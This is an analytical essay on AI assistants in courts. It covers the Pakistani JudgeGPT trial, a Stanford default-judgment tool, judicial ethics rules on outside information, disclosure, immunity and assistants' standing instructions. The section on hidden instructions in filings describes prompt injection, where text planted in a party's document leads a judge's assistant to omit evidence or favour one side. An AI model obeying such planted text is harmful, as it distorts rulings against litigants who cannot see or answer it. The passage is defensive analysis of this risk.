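Short experiments with students and volunteers can't show what happens when working judges have an AI assistant for months. The largest test of this took place in Pakistan, where Mehmood and colleagues gave trial judges their JudgeGPT assistant and published the results in July 2026. A Stanford study from the same month, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested a narrower tool that checks debt cases against a list of legal requirements. Both studies found faster work and no loss of quality, but the reliability of the quality finding depends heavily on how they measured it.

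### The Pakistani trial

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. About half of its trial judges, 1,559 people from 118 districts, volunteered for the trial. Mehmood and colleagues assigned them at random to three groups:

- 1,197 judges got JudgeGPT and a course on how to use it.
- 180 judges got JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology.
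- 182 judges got only the general course.

The JudgeGPT course had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with homework and a final project. Judges practiced research, summarizing and drafting, and learned to check the answers against the sources. The general course covered search tools, machine learning and bias in AI.

The JudgeGPT course increased use. After 40 weeks, judges who took it had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts, compared with about 20 logins and fewer than 50 prompts for judges who had the tool but took the general course. The number of people who used JudgeGPT at least once in a month later fell, from 692 in March 2025 to 234 of the 1,531 account holders in May 2026. Some users may have moved to newer chatbots.

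In a survey about three months after the courses, 55% of judges in the third group said they used some AI system in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever judges had found for themselves, rather than with no AI.

The groups were also less comparable than a single random draw would have made them. In their registered plan, Mehmood and colleagues describe two draws. In February 2024 they divided 979 judges into 487 who started at once and 492 who would start in September. In October they divided 580 later applicants into 218 who would be trained and two comparison groups of 180 and 182. The comparison groups therefore contained only later applicants, who had reported lighter workloads and less confidence in their legal research than the first volunteers. Across the whole trial, the JudgeGPT course and access raised the share of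 judges who used AI frequently by about 14 percentage points. When the researchers counted only the 218 trained judges from the second draw, the increase was 8 points, which could easily be due to chance.

### From trained judges to closed cases

Pakistan publishes the number of closed cases for each district but not for each judge. Mehmood and colleagues therefore calculated how exposed each district was to the first round of training:

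*exposure = judges assigned to the JudgeGPT course in March 2024 / judges working in the district in 2023*

They then tested whether more exposed districts closed more cases in 2024 than in the three years before, a method that economists call difference-in-differences:

*cases closed = β × exposure (2024 only) + the district's usual level + the national change that year + staffing + chance*

A district would close an estimated 9,239 more cases a year (β) if its exposure rose from zero to 100%. The median district had an exposure of about 20%, so it would close 0.2 × 9,239, or 1,848, more cases. That is 6.3% of the 29,201 cases an average district closes in a year.

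Exposure was only partly random. For example, if eight of a district's 20 judges volunteer and four win a place in the first round, exposure is 20%. If only two volunteer in another district of 20 judges and one wins a place, exposure is 5%. The draw determined which volunteers went first, but not how many judges volunteered in each district. If districts with more volunteers were also modernizing in other ways, the estimate of JudgeGPT's effect would include the effects of those changes. The researchers found that exposed districts had looked much like the others before the trial, which is reassuring but can't rule out differences that began in 2024. They also had only one year of data after the training.

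That year was also unusual. Pakistan's courts closed 3.7 million cases in 2021, 1.8 million in 2022, 3.3 million in 2023 and 5.0 million in 2024. The formula removes a national surge only if the surge adds the same number of cases in every district, but a real one would add far more in Karachi than in a small district. If larger districts happened to have more exposure, part of the surge could be mistaken for an effect of JudgeGPT. However, the estimate stayed positive when the researchers left out one region at a time.

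The size of the effect is hard to believe. If a fifth of the judges raised their district's output by 6.3% and the others worked as before, each trained judge must have closed about 32% more cases, or roughly 450 extra cases a year in an average district. Yet these judges each sent JudgeGPT only a little over 200 prompts in 40 weeks, so each prompt would have to account for about two extra cases. The course itself may have helped them work faster, and one good template can serve many cases, but these probably don't explain the whole effect.

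The exposure measure is a share of judges, so it can't exceed 1, but a published summary table gives it an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, without explanation. The mistake may be confined to the table, but somebody needs to find it before courts rely on the 6.3% figure. The researchers' estimate that JudgeGPT saves $38.50 for every dollar spent depends on the same figure and omits the labor costs of developing and supporting the tool.

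JudgeGPT combined with training may well have helped courts close more cases, but the trial doesn't reliably show how many more. It can't measure the tool's effect without training, because the judges given access alone started in 2025, after the court data end. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* calls the gains a likely minimum, since JudgeGPT ran on GPT-4 and newer models are better. A better model might save more time, but judges might also check its output less.

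### Appeals and written opinions

The appeal rate was practically unchanged. Litigants appealed about 19 of every 1,000 closed cases, and Mehmood and colleagues estimate that the rate fell by about 0.17 per 1,000 at median exposure. That drop is less than 1% of the average and is not statistically significant under their strictest correction.

The researchers also collected about 4,000 opinions that judges had written before and after the trial and submitted through the courses. GPT-5-mini, an AI model, compared earlier and later opinions by the same judge for clarity, facts and legal reasoning. It rated the later opinion better 59% of the time for judges with JudgeGPT and its course, and 42% of the time for judges without JudgeGPT. The comparison covered only 259 judges, and a test better suited to the data could not rule out that JudgeGPT had no effect.

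To check the model's preferences, two Pakistani lawyers each compared 90 pairs of opinions without knowing which was written first. Excluding ties, their choices matched the model's 70.6% of the time and each other's 73.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The length and readability of opinions hardly changed. The trained judges cited about three fewer statutes and precedents per opinion than the group without JudgeGPT, which averaged 7.4. The decline is not significant by the usual test, and Mehmood and colleagues treat it that way, but the more suitable test did find a difference in citations between the groups. Citation counts can't show whether the judges cut padding or overlooked relevant law.

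To measure bias, the AI model scored each opinion from 0 to 3 for language hostile to women and for appeals to Islamic authority beyond what the case required. Neither score clearly changed. But the margin of error for the gender score was more than half the average score in the group without JudgeGPT, so the study could have missed a substantial change. The gender score also doesn't measure how often women won their cases.

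### What judges asked JudgeGPT to do

An AI model sorted the conversations in the chat logs by what the judge seemed to want. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided the substance and wanted JudgeGPT to write or edit the text. Another fifth were what Mehmood and colleagues call "substantive AI delegation", in which the judge supplied little more than the facts and asked for a decision, the reasoning or a complete opinion.

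Requests to choose an outcome made up about 8% of the average judge's conversations with the AI assistant. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over a family business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" Another asked whether the accused in a smuggling case was entitled to bail.

Judges who took the JudgeGPT course used the tool more to improve and summarize text, and less for open legal questions, which the course had warned were risky. They were also more likely to decide the substance themselves and leave only the writing to JudgeGPT. In discussing these results, the researchers do not mention any drop in judges delegating substantive work to the tool.

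The course increased use so much that trained judges could delegate more overall even if a smaller share of their prompts delegated something substantive. If that share were a fifth for an untrained judge and a tenth for a trained one, the untrained judge would have sent fewer than ten such prompts in 40 weeks and the trained judge more than 20.

The logs may overstate or understate how much judges relied on AI. The AI model that sorted them had only the judges' prompts, not JudgeGPT's answers or the rulings that followed. A judge who asked for the "fate" of the case may have already reached a decision and wanted a second opinion, as the Cartagena judge apparently did. Another may have had ChatGPT write a judgment and then asked JudgeGPT only to correct the grammar.

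### The Default Assistant

The Stanford study dealt with default judgments, in which a court rules for the plaintiff because the defendant never answered the lawsuit. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receive as many as 30,000 requests for such judgments in debt cases every year. The court's research attorneys have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen requirements. Many of the plaintiffs are debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them.

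The Default Assistant searches a case file separately for each requirement. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out relevant quotes and tables, and the software discards any it can't find in the original documents. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and links its explanation to the pages. This is a much narrower task than summarizing a record, because the law already specifies what to look for.

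*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* tested the tool on 66 law students, who first had 80 minutes of training designed with one of the court's attorneys. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the tool and gave them 12 real cases each, with ten minutes per case. They scored the students against the majority view of three trained assistants who had reviewed each file. The analysis covers 204 reviews in each group, far fewer in total than the 792 that 66 students with 12 cases each would produce, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

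| Requirement | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool | Reduction in errors | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 62% | 30% |
| Last payment date and deadline for suing | 78% | 88% | 47% | 34% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 48% | 31% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 44% | 18% |
| Proof that the defendant agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 60% | 7% |
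| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 57% | 30% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 5% | 24% |

Only the first three reductions in errors are statistically significant. On average, the students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the requirements and spent 26% less time on each. They gained most on requirements that otherwise meant searching the file for a date or an amount.

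A more accurate review can help either party. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, which helps debt buyers. For example, students without the tool passed 69% of the files that had no minor defects, while those with it passed 82%. The tool helped defendants most when a debt buyer had asked for more than its complaint allowed. Each group did 18 reviews of such files, and students caught the problem in 11 without the tool and 17 with it.

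The gains for defendants with the strongest objections were much smaller. In 11 reviews per group, the file had a defect that should have prevented any judgment, such as a lawsuit filed too late. Students caught the defect in eight of these reviews without the tool and in nine with it. The court had granted judgment in every file. The students' extra time and explicit checklist may therefore have protected these defendants more than the AI did.

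### When the Default Assistant was wrong

Students caught most of the tool's mistakes, but in a few cases for each requirement they accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that students without the tool had judged correctly. The benefit of following correct recommendations outweighed these errors. Students also sometimes rejected correct recommendations. On whether the amount requested matched the complaint, they overrode slightly more correct recommendations than wrong ones, so they were right 91% of the time, compared with 93% for the tool alone.

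These results come from a single four-hour session with people who knew they were taking part in a study. A court attorney who has seen the tool give correct answers for six months may check it less carefully. But an experienced attorney would recognize some mistakes that a student would miss. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the Los Angeles court that could test both possibilities.

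They also tested the tool on its own, without users, by replacing the defendants' names with names that people associate with different races and genders. Its average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups.

### Whether different people won

Neither study shows whether AI assistance changed who won. Mehmood and colleagues don't report how often plaintiffs won, or how often judges granted bail or convicted defendants. The opinions they collected could have provided a first estimate, and their bias scores already accounted for each case's outcome. In Los Angeles the court had already ruled, so the students' work could not affect the outcome. The risk-score trial in the review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi did measure the effect on judges' decisions.

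A trial would need to measure more than how many applicants win. Suppose judges grant bail to 40 of 100 applicants both with and without an assistant. The assistant might have changed nothing, or it might have led judges to deny bail to ten people who would otherwise have got it and grant it to ten others. If the number rose to 50 with the assistant, the count couldn't show whether the ten extra grants were mistakes or corrected mistakes judges made without it.

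Reviewers would have to check a sample of the rulings against the record without knowing which judges had the assistant. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that having legal experts evaluate large numbers of judgments was not feasible. Reviewing a few hundred might be, since the Stanford researchers had assistants check 188 files three times each. Their task was easier, though, because a date of last payment is either in the file or not. In a contested trial, competent lawyers can disagree about the right result, so reviewers could identify clear errors but would have to leave many close cases undecided.

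Judging the quality of the writing is a poor substitute for this review. The two lawyers in the Pakistani study compared opinions without seeing the case files. If an opinion on the dismissed driver had left out his text messages about the faulty lock, they would have had no way to know, and they might still have found it clear. Language models are particularly good at making text clear and orderly, so scores for writing could rise even if the decisions got worse. An AI evaluator might also prefer prose that another AI helped to write.

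### Appeal rates as a measure of quality

An appeal at least comes from someone who knows the case and thinks the judge was wrong. A sharp rise in appeals would have been a warning sign, and the Pakistani trial found none. But the appeal rate depends on how often people challenge decisions as well as on how often judges make mistakes:

*appeals per 1,000 cases = 1,000 × (share wrong × chance of appeal if wrong + share right × chance of appeal if right)*

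Suppose 10% of a court's decisions are wrong, and the losing parties appeal 2.4% of the wrong decisions and 1.9% of the right ones. The court would have 19.5 appeals per 1,000 cases, close to the Pakistani average. Now suppose an assistant doubles the share of wrong decisions to 20% but also makes them more convincing, so that the losing parties appeal only 1.5% of them. The appeal rate would fall to 18.2 per 1,000 even though the court was making twice as many mistakes.

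These numbers are invented, but a well-written opinion can plausibly discourage an appeal, and improving judges' writing was one of JudgeGPT's main uses. The losing party would also need to notice the mistake, which is hard, especially without a lawyer, if an AI summary left out a fact and the opinion never mentions it.

The Pakistani figures also leave out appeals to the provincial High Courts, covering only those that other judges hear within the district courts. Mehmood and colleagues could not yet measure how many decisions the higher courts reversed, because appeals there can take years. A reversal rate would be more informative, but would still cover only the cases that somebody had the money and patience to appeal.

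An appeal rate can miss many errors. In Los Angeles debt collection cases, only 6% of defendants respond to the lawsuit, and someone who never answered is unlikely to appeal. The Stanford researchers audited 188 default judgments the court had granted and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% should have been for less money, and 32% contained errors that the plaintiff should have had to correct first.

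## What the parties are entitled to know and answer

The parties usually know the case file better than anyone else, so they could catch many of an assistant's mistakes and omissions if they knew what it had given the judge. Courts have long accepted that each side may answer whatever reaches the judge. Codes of judicial ethics turn that principle into specific duties, but most are older than language models, and it is unclear how the duties apply to an assistant.

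### Rule 2.9 and the Bangalore Principles

In 2017 so many people emailed the judges of a US federal appeals court about President Trump's travel ban that the court's technicians had to build a filter. According to *Judicial Ex Parte Communication Laws and Policies* (2017), the clerk of court then sent all the parties a notice about the emails. The judges may have ignored the emails, but the parties could not have answered them without the notice.

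The American Bar Association's Model Code of Judicial Conduct, which most states have adopted in some version, deals with such messages in Rule 2.9. The full text appears in Minnesota Judicial Branch's *2007 ABA Model Code vs. Minn. Code of Judicial Conduct*. Four of its provisions matter for an assistant:

- A judge may not consider *ex parte* communications (contact about a case while one side is absent) or other communications made outside the parties' presence. This covers messages from law teachers and other outsiders too.
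- If such a message reaches the judge by accident and bears on the substance of the case, the judge must promptly tell the parties what it contained and let them respond.
- A judge may not investigate the facts independently, on paper or online. The judge may consider only the evidence and facts open to judicial notice, meaning facts that a court can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them.
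- A judge may consult court staff whose job is to help with decisions, but must make reasonable efforts to avoid learning facts from outside the record and must still decide personally.

The Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct, which an international group of senior judges completed in 2002, set a similar standard for judges worldwide. They require judges to decide on their own assessment of the facts, free of "extraneous influences", and to be impartial in how they reach a decision as well as in the decision itself. A judge who relied on a secret source could therefore breach them even if the ruling was correct. But the Principles do not list in detail whom or what a judge may consult, so they give less guidance on assistants than Rule 2.9 does.

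### Staff, expert or reference book

Rule 2.9 doesn't mention AI, and what a judge owes the parties depends on which familiar source of help the assistant most resembles.

| If the assistant counts as | Must the judge tell the parties? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Court staff | No | The judge must try to avoid facts from outside the record and must decide personally |
| An outside legal expert | Yes, in advance, with a chance to object and to answer the advice | The expert must be disinterested and give written advice about the law |
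| A reference book | No | The judge may use it to learn the law, not to investigate the facts of the case |

There is good reason to treat an AI assistant as staff, since it does much of a law clerk's work, but Rule 2.9 also expects judges to supervise their staff, and the supplier of a commercial product decides much of how it behaves. *Towards Transparency*, a column in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, points out that a research tool may contain hidden standing instructions about which precedents to favor and which details to emphasize. A judge may have no way to find out about these instructions, even though the judge could ask a clerk where an opinion came from.

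The rule for experts would give the parties far more protection. The judge would have to name the assistant and the subject beforehand, then let both sides respond to its answer. That might work for one difficult question about foreign law, but a judge who asked 20 questions while preparing to rule on a motion would have to send the parties 20 notices. The requirement that the expert be disinterested would also be hard to meet if the assistant's supplier was a party to the case or to a similar one. The rule covers only advice about the law, so it would not authorize a summary of the evidence.

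An AI assistant differs from a reference book, which is the most convenient comparison for judges because they can consult one without telling anyone. The parties can read the same book, and its author wrote it without knowing about their case. An assistant writes its answer for this judge and this case, and may answer differently if asked again tomorrow. The comparison works better when the assistant only finds passages in a fixed text. Butler writes in *Reimagining justice* that Judge Dominguez Braswell, for example, uploaded her court's rules and standing orders to an AI tool and told it to cite a rule in every answer and to say when it could not answer.

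The National Center for State Courts' *AI & the courts* raises a much stricter possibility, that AI-generated material could arguably count as outside information that has improperly entered the judge's decision. If this applied to everything an assistant produces, it would forbid even an accurate summary of the trial transcript. That seems too broad, because both parties already have the transcript. But the stricter view is right about a summary that contains an error. If the assistant invents a witness, as happened in the transcript summary that a federal judge described, the judge has received information from outside the record.

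An AI assistant is like a reference book when it locates a rule and like court staff when it summarizes the file. When a judge asks a public chatbot who should win, the answer is closest to advice from an outside expert, and the judge should either tell the parties or not ask. A clerk may give the same opinion without the parties being told, but the court has chosen the clerk and bound them to secrecy and conflict rules. A court has a better reason to treat an AI tool as staff if it has tested the tool and controls its settings and sources.

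Massachusetts has a version of the staff rule that would suit an AI research assistant. Under the state Supreme Judicial Court's *Rule 2.9 Ex parte communications* (2015), if staff give a judge information from outside the record despite the judge's precautions, the judge may not base a decision on it without telling the parties and letting them respond. Judges could apply this rule without deciding whether software can be "staff", because the duty depends on where the information came from.

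### Facts from the open web

Suppose the judge in the dismissed driver's case wonders whether the locks on that model of van often fail. The assistant searches the web and finds a recall notice from the manufacturer. The notice could win the case for the driver, but the company might have been able to show that the recall covered only older vans.

The American Bar Association's ethics committee addressed judges' online searches in Formal Opinion 478. Judges may go online to find cases that the parties did not cite, according to ABA Journal's *May judges search the internet for facts?*. They generally may not look for "adjudicative facts", which are facts about the people in the case, including who did what, when, how and why, unless those facts are open to judicial notice. Retired judge McKoski (2018) explains in *Opinion warns against judges doing online research on facts related to cases*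 that even then, the judge must tell the parties beforehand and let them respond.

Judge Richard Posner gave the best-known defense of looking beyond the record in *Rowe v. Gibson* (2015). A prisoner claimed that officials had denied him timely medicine for his stomach condition. A doctor's statement supported the officials, but Posner also consulted medical websites. The prisoner could neither find nor afford an expert, and Posner thought that ignoring the websites would make a "heartless … fetish of adversary procedure", according to *Judges, Arbitrators, and the Internet*. The dissenting judge called the research an "unprecedented departure" from an appeals court's proper role. A third judge agreed with Posner about the result but thought the court could have reached it from the record alone.

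Posner was right that strict rules can hurt a litigant who can't afford experts. But a judge can help that litigant without keeping the research private. The judge in the driver's case could send both sides the recall notice and give them a week to comment, or ask the company for the van's repair history. The company would then have a chance to explain why the recall did not apply.

An assistant also makes it easier to break the rule by accident. A judge who uses a search engine knows that they are searching, but an agent may search the web without being asked. The judge might ask only for a summary of the manager's evidence about the lock and receive a paragraph that mixes the evidence with something from an online forum. Section 5.2 of the Quebec guidelines reduces this risk by limiting searches to fixed and closed sources, such as a specific document that the judge supplies. In section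 4.2, the Cour supérieure du Québec and the other Quebec courts also advise judges not to use AI to obtain outside information or analysis that could influence the decision unless the parties have had a chance to debate it.

The results of online legal research can be slanted even when the research is permitted. Butler reports Dominguez Braswell's warning that an AI tool asked about employment discrimination law may rely more on articles by employers' lawyers, because larger firms publish more. The parties can respond to such an article if the judge cites it, but not if the assistant repeats its view in an explanation of the law without citing it, because they won't know it was used.

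### Facts from the model's training

Switching off web search doesn't stop a model from using what it learned in training. The assistant might recognize the van and add that its locks are unreliable, without any sign that the statement comes from outside the file. If newspapers covered the case before the model's training ended, it may have learned about evidence that the judge later excluded.

The judge asked only for a summary, so it would be odd to call this an investigation by the judge. But Rule 2.9 also lets judges consider only the evidence and facts open to judicial notice, whether or not they went looking for anything else. A judge who used the claim about the locks would breach that rule. If the claim counts as an accidental communication about the substance of the case, the judge would have to tell the parties even without intending to use it. Telling them would be safer anyway,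 because a judge can't be sure of forgetting the claim.

Requiring the assistant to cite a page of the record for every factual statement would expose the claim about the locks, because no page supports it. This works less well when background information affects how the model interprets a real page. Suppose the driver texted "lock playing up again". An assistant with background information about the recall might summarize this as a report of a recurring manufacturing fault and correctly cite the page with the text message. Only someone who opened the page would see that the driver had said nothing about the cause.

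An assistant, like a clerk, needs general knowledge to read a file, such as knowing that a thief can open an unlocked van. It is hard to separate knowledge that helps the assistant understand the evidence from knowledge that adds to the evidence. How an electronic lock works is useful background, but if someone uses it to decide whether this lock failed on June 4, the parties should have a chance to dispute it.

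### Hidden instructions in filings

Section 6 of the Quebec guidelines warns that documents from the parties or other people may contain hidden information or instructions that could improperly influence an AI tool. Because a language model receives the judge's request and the uploaded document together, it may treat a sentence in the document as part of the request. Developers train models to resist this, but a court can't assume that the training will always work.

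A hidden instruction in a document is in effect a private message to the judge's assistant. The opposing lawyer may have received the same document but has no reason to suspect that it contains hidden text. The judge doesn't see the message either, which makes it harder to deal with than the emails about the travel ban. The instruction might lead the assistant to leave something out or describe one party slightly more kindly, and a judge reading the summary might not notice.

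The Quebec courts tell judges not to give an AI tool such documents without first checking their content, source and format. The optional worksheet calls for "reasonable vigilance" about source, format and plausibility. Shniger complains that the courts don't explain what check would be enough. The complaint is fair, because few judges know how to check a file for hidden text. The court's technical staff and the supplier are better able to check every filing, for example with software that gives the assistant only the text a human reader would see. The judge would still need to read important documents, since no filter catches everything.

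Rule 2.9's procedure for accidental communications is a sensible model for a judge who finds a hidden instruction. The judge would show the instruction to all the parties, explain which summaries it might have affected, and let them respond before relying on any of those summaries. The judge should not assume that the party who filed the document knew about the instruction, because the party may have received the document from a bank, an employer or a website. A deliberate attempt to influence the assistant would deserve a penalty, but an innocent party should not lose a case because of somebody else's text.

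### The dispute over disclosure

A judge could tell the parties only that an assistant was involved, describe what it did, or show them what it wrote. The judge could do this before the ruling, when the parties can still respond, or in the ruling itself.

The Canadian Judicial Council's 2026 guidelines don't typically require an individual judge to do any of this. As Mach reports, the Council compares AI to law clerks, legal researchers, translation software and spell checkers, which judges also use without announcing it. But courts as institutions must be open about which AI tools they use and how, and be ready to explain how they evaluated, approved and secured them.

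Some American judges and scholars oppose compulsory disclosure more strongly. In a webinar that Butler describes, Dominguez Braswell and Amy Cyphert both rejected it as counterproductive. "It creates a chilling effect," Dominguez Braswell said, at a time when judges need to try the tools to learn about them. She wants judges to explain their use of AI to the public voluntarily, and she has described her own tools and instructions in some detail.

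Slaw's column takes the opposite view of secrecy and proposes a public register of AI tools in Canadian courts, modelled on the Canadian government's AI Register, which began in November 2025 and had 409 entries when the column appeared. A university or legal charity could run the court register. Courts would submit entries voluntarily, and chief justices would collect information about individual judges' use. The column concedes that nobody knows whether the register would discourage judges from using AI, but argues that it could equally help them copy good uses from one another, and that discouraging risky uses would be no loss.

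The register would clearly help the public but would do much less for the parties. The engineer in the age discrimination case could learn from it that the court had bought a summarizing tool, but not whether the judge had used it on her 3,000 pages. She therefore wouldn't know whether to check the ruling for facts that a summary might have left out.

Voluntary disclosure can leave the parties unsure whether a judge used AI in their case. Rodriguez, the trial judge in *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, on which he compared his staff with an AI tool, told the Wall Street Journal that he had used AI on parts of a case about Texas election law. When the appeal came before the Fifth Circuit in February 2026, the court noted that it was "uncertain" whether he had meant the same case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026).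 A sentence in the original ruling stating whether he had used AI would have removed the doubt.

Courts often expect more openness about AI from lawyers than from judges. Paul Crampton, chief justice of Canada's Federal Court, said in National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know* that "the other party should know" too. He reasoned that people who know AI wrote part of a filing may check its citations more carefully instead of assuming they are right. The same reasoning applies to a party reading a judgment, even though the judge takes responsibility for the text, because a lawyer who signs a brief also takes responsibility for it.

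The better argument for treating judges differently is that they need privacy to change their minds. If every question to an assistant became public, lawyers could study the judge's doubts and losing parties could cite each one as a ground of appeal. This is a good reason to protect the judge's prompts and draft reasoning, but it hardly applies to disclosing that AI summarized the exhibits.

Keeping AI use secret doesn't stop people from suspecting it. In a British case, Mr. Elsbury noticed repeated patterns in the tax authority's letters rejecting claims for research tax credits and suspected that AI had been involved. The authority refused to confirm or deny it, saying that an answer could help fraudsters. Craggs (2025) reports in *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims* that a tribunal ordered the authority to answer because the public interest in openness was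 stronger. The order rested on freedom of information law, so it creates no duty for judges, but litigants can look for similar patterns in a judgment.

### What the judge disclosed in VP Evans

The British tax judge Christopher McNall told the parties about his use of AI without being asked. His First-tier Tribunal decision in *VP Evans* concerned which documents the tax authority had to hand over in appeals worth about £15 million. He acknowledged that judges generally have no duty to describe their preparation but thought describing it was appropriate here. He listed the five sets of written arguments he had considered and cited official guidance that encouraged tribunals to use available technology. He also stated that he alone had weighed the arguments and decided the terms of the order.

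His disclosure took seven or eight paragraphs and revealed nothing confidential. Once the parties knew that Copilot had summarized their written arguments, they could compare the decision with their own papers and look for missing points. They then had 56 days to apply for permission to appeal.

However, McNall did not attach the summaries, and the decision doesn't mention any opportunity for the parties to correct them before he ruled. He quoted a test from an earlier case that a fair reading of the decision must make clear that the judge exercised independent judgment. A reader can apply that test to the reasons, but can't tell from them who first thought of each one. For example, McNall adopted a middle course between the two sides' positions on some of the documents, which looks like independent judgment, but a language model could have suggested it too. The parties had to take his word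 that the judgment was his own, as they would if a clerk had helped.

Showing the parties part of the assistant's work before the hearing would do more to prevent mistakes. A judge could send both sides a purely descriptive chronology and invite corrections. The driver's lawyer would probably notice within minutes that the text messages about the lock were missing. The chronology would reveal little about the likely result, certainly less than the tentative rulings that California judges issue.

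The parties might waste time and money arguing over the chronology, and a litigant without a lawyer might not reply, so that all the corrections came from the company. These risks would be out of proportion for a short procedural motion. They seem reasonable when the judge will rely on a summary of a long record instead of reading it all, because the parties may then be the only people able to catch an omission. Judges do not need to tell the parties when they use software only to correct spelling.

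Quebec's optional worksheet comes close to recognizing this. In its last step, the judge considers whether their use of AI could withstand an explanation to a colleague, a review by the institution and a hypothetical disclosure without harming public confidence. This may stop a judge from doing something embarrassing, but the judge still has to guess how the parties would react, when the judge could often tell them.

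### Immunity and appeals

In August 2026 a federal court in Nevada considered a lawsuit from a litigant who believed that AI alone had decided his motions. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself in his divorce, had filed five motions with a Nevada judge, Mari Parlade. She denied them all as frivolous, saying they lacked a heading required by local rules. Yona explains in *No Can Sue* that Phillips had included the heading, but not entirely in capital letters. Phillips concluded that an AI system had missed it and that Parlade had never checked, and he sued her.

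This was thin evidence, since a hurried clerk or a simple word search could have made the same mistake. Judge Gloria Navarro did not decide whether Parlade had used AI, because she found that Parlade was immune from the lawsuit either way. American judges have absolute immunity for judicial acts, even mistaken or malicious ones, unless they clearly have no jurisdiction at all. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made*, sets out the four things a court considers when deciding whether an act is judicial:

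- whether it is a normal judicial function;
- whether the events occurred in the judge's chambers;
- whether the dispute centered on a case before the judge; and
- whether the events arose from dealing with the judge in an official capacity.

Phillips argued that a ruling without any human thought could not be a judicial act. Navarro answered that "issuing a judicial ruling is clearly a normal judicial function" and dismissed the case for good. Her test depends on the kind of act, not on how the judge performed it. Under that test, a judge who decided a motion by tossing a coin would probably be immune too, but an appeals court would be unlikely to uphold the ruling. The decision therefore doesn't permit judges to delegate rulings to AI. It leaves open whether such use is lawful, as Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* notes.

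A litigant can also complain to a judicial conduct body, which may discipline the judge but normally can't change the ruling. Judges can reduce their risk of discipline by asking for advice first. In Pennsylvania, a judge who follows an advisory opinion from the state's Judicial Ethics Advisory Board is entitled to have that count substantially in any disciplinary decision, according to the board's *General Ethics Guidance No. 2-2025* (2025). Following the board's general guidance on AI gives less protection.

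To change the result, the losing party has to ask the judge to correct the ruling, appeal, or in some cases seek a writ (an order from a higher court). These remedies work well for errors visible in the ruling. ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* reports that a Georgia appeals court overturned a divorce decree after finding that the trial judge's order relied on fake cases. Phillips would not have needed to prove anything about AI on appeal either. If the local rule did not require capital letters, Parlade's denial was wrong no matter who or what had read Phillips's motions.

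An appeal is much less useful when the influence on a judge leaves no trace in the ruling. The appeals court reviews the record, which doesn't include the assistant's summary, and litigants generally can't question judges about how they reached a decision. American appeals courts also defer to a trial judge's findings of fact, partly because that judge has seen the evidence. If the judge saw mainly a summary, there is less reason to defer, but the appeals court won't know that. Even a party who finds out may have to show that the error could have affected the result, which is difficult without seeing what the judge saw.

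Courts could make such an appeal possible by keeping a sealed copy of any summary a judge relied on. A party who identified a specific gap, such as a ruling that never mentions the driver's text messages, could ask the appeals court to inspect the copy. The judge's notes and prompts would stay private unless the court needed them. The court could compare the summary with the record to see whether the messages are missing, without asking the trial judge to remember what influenced the decision. That is a reason to keep the copy, even though some judges would object that nobody keeps clerks' memos for this purpose.

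## Rules of conduct for the assistant

Disclosure and appeals deal with an assistant's mistakes only after it makes them. A court can also shape the assistant's behavior beforehand by writing standing instructions, which the software puts before every question. Users usually can't see such instructions, but Mehmood and colleagues published the ones they wrote for JudgeGPT, the assistant in the Pakistani trial.

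### JudgeGPT's standing instructions

The 85-word printed text defines the model's role as "a helpful legal assistant" to a Pakistani judge "in all of his/her work", and lists research, summarizing, drafting, translation and administrative tasks as examples. The model must base its answers on what the judge supplies, current Pakistani law and the cases it receives, and it may cite only those cases. The text also allows legal jargon.

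The rule about citations is the most useful part because software can check whether the model has followed it. But it covers only cases, so the model could still cite a statute from memory. Another sentence wrongly describes the model as having cases "with the full text of judgments", when the search supplies only ten passages. A model that relied on this sentence could present a passage as if it were the whole decision.

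The printed instructions do not cover balance between the parties, adverse authority or omissions, so an assistant could follow them all and still summarize only the company's evidence or cite only decisions that favor the company. They also don't rule out requests for a decision. "All of his/her work" includes deciding cases, and some judges did ask JudgeGPT who should win.

Mehmood and colleagues write that the prompt discourages unsafe or inappropriate uses. None of the sentences they print from it does this, so the full prompt may be longer. Otherwise, they relied mainly on training judges in what to avoid.

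### Rules for law clerks and for OpenAI's models

Clerks to US federal judges have much more detailed rules. Under the Federal Judicial Center's *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020), they must give the judge arguments and precedents "from all points of view", however strongly they feel about the right result. They check the lawyers' citations and search for controlling precedent that the lawyers overlooked. They may disagree with the judge when asked, but must then carry out the judge's decision faithfully.

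The U.S. Courts' *Code of Conduct for Judicial Employees* forbids clerks from improperly favoring a litigant in their work. Clerks also may not work on a case if they know they are biased for or against a party or have personal knowledge of disputed facts. A clerk who had witnessed the disputed events would have to step aside, but nobody disqualifies a language model that was trained on newspaper reports of them.

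The code does not cover contractors, though courts may impose the same or similar standards on them. It was presumably written with people in mind, but a court could write many of a clerk's duties into its contract with an AI supplier.

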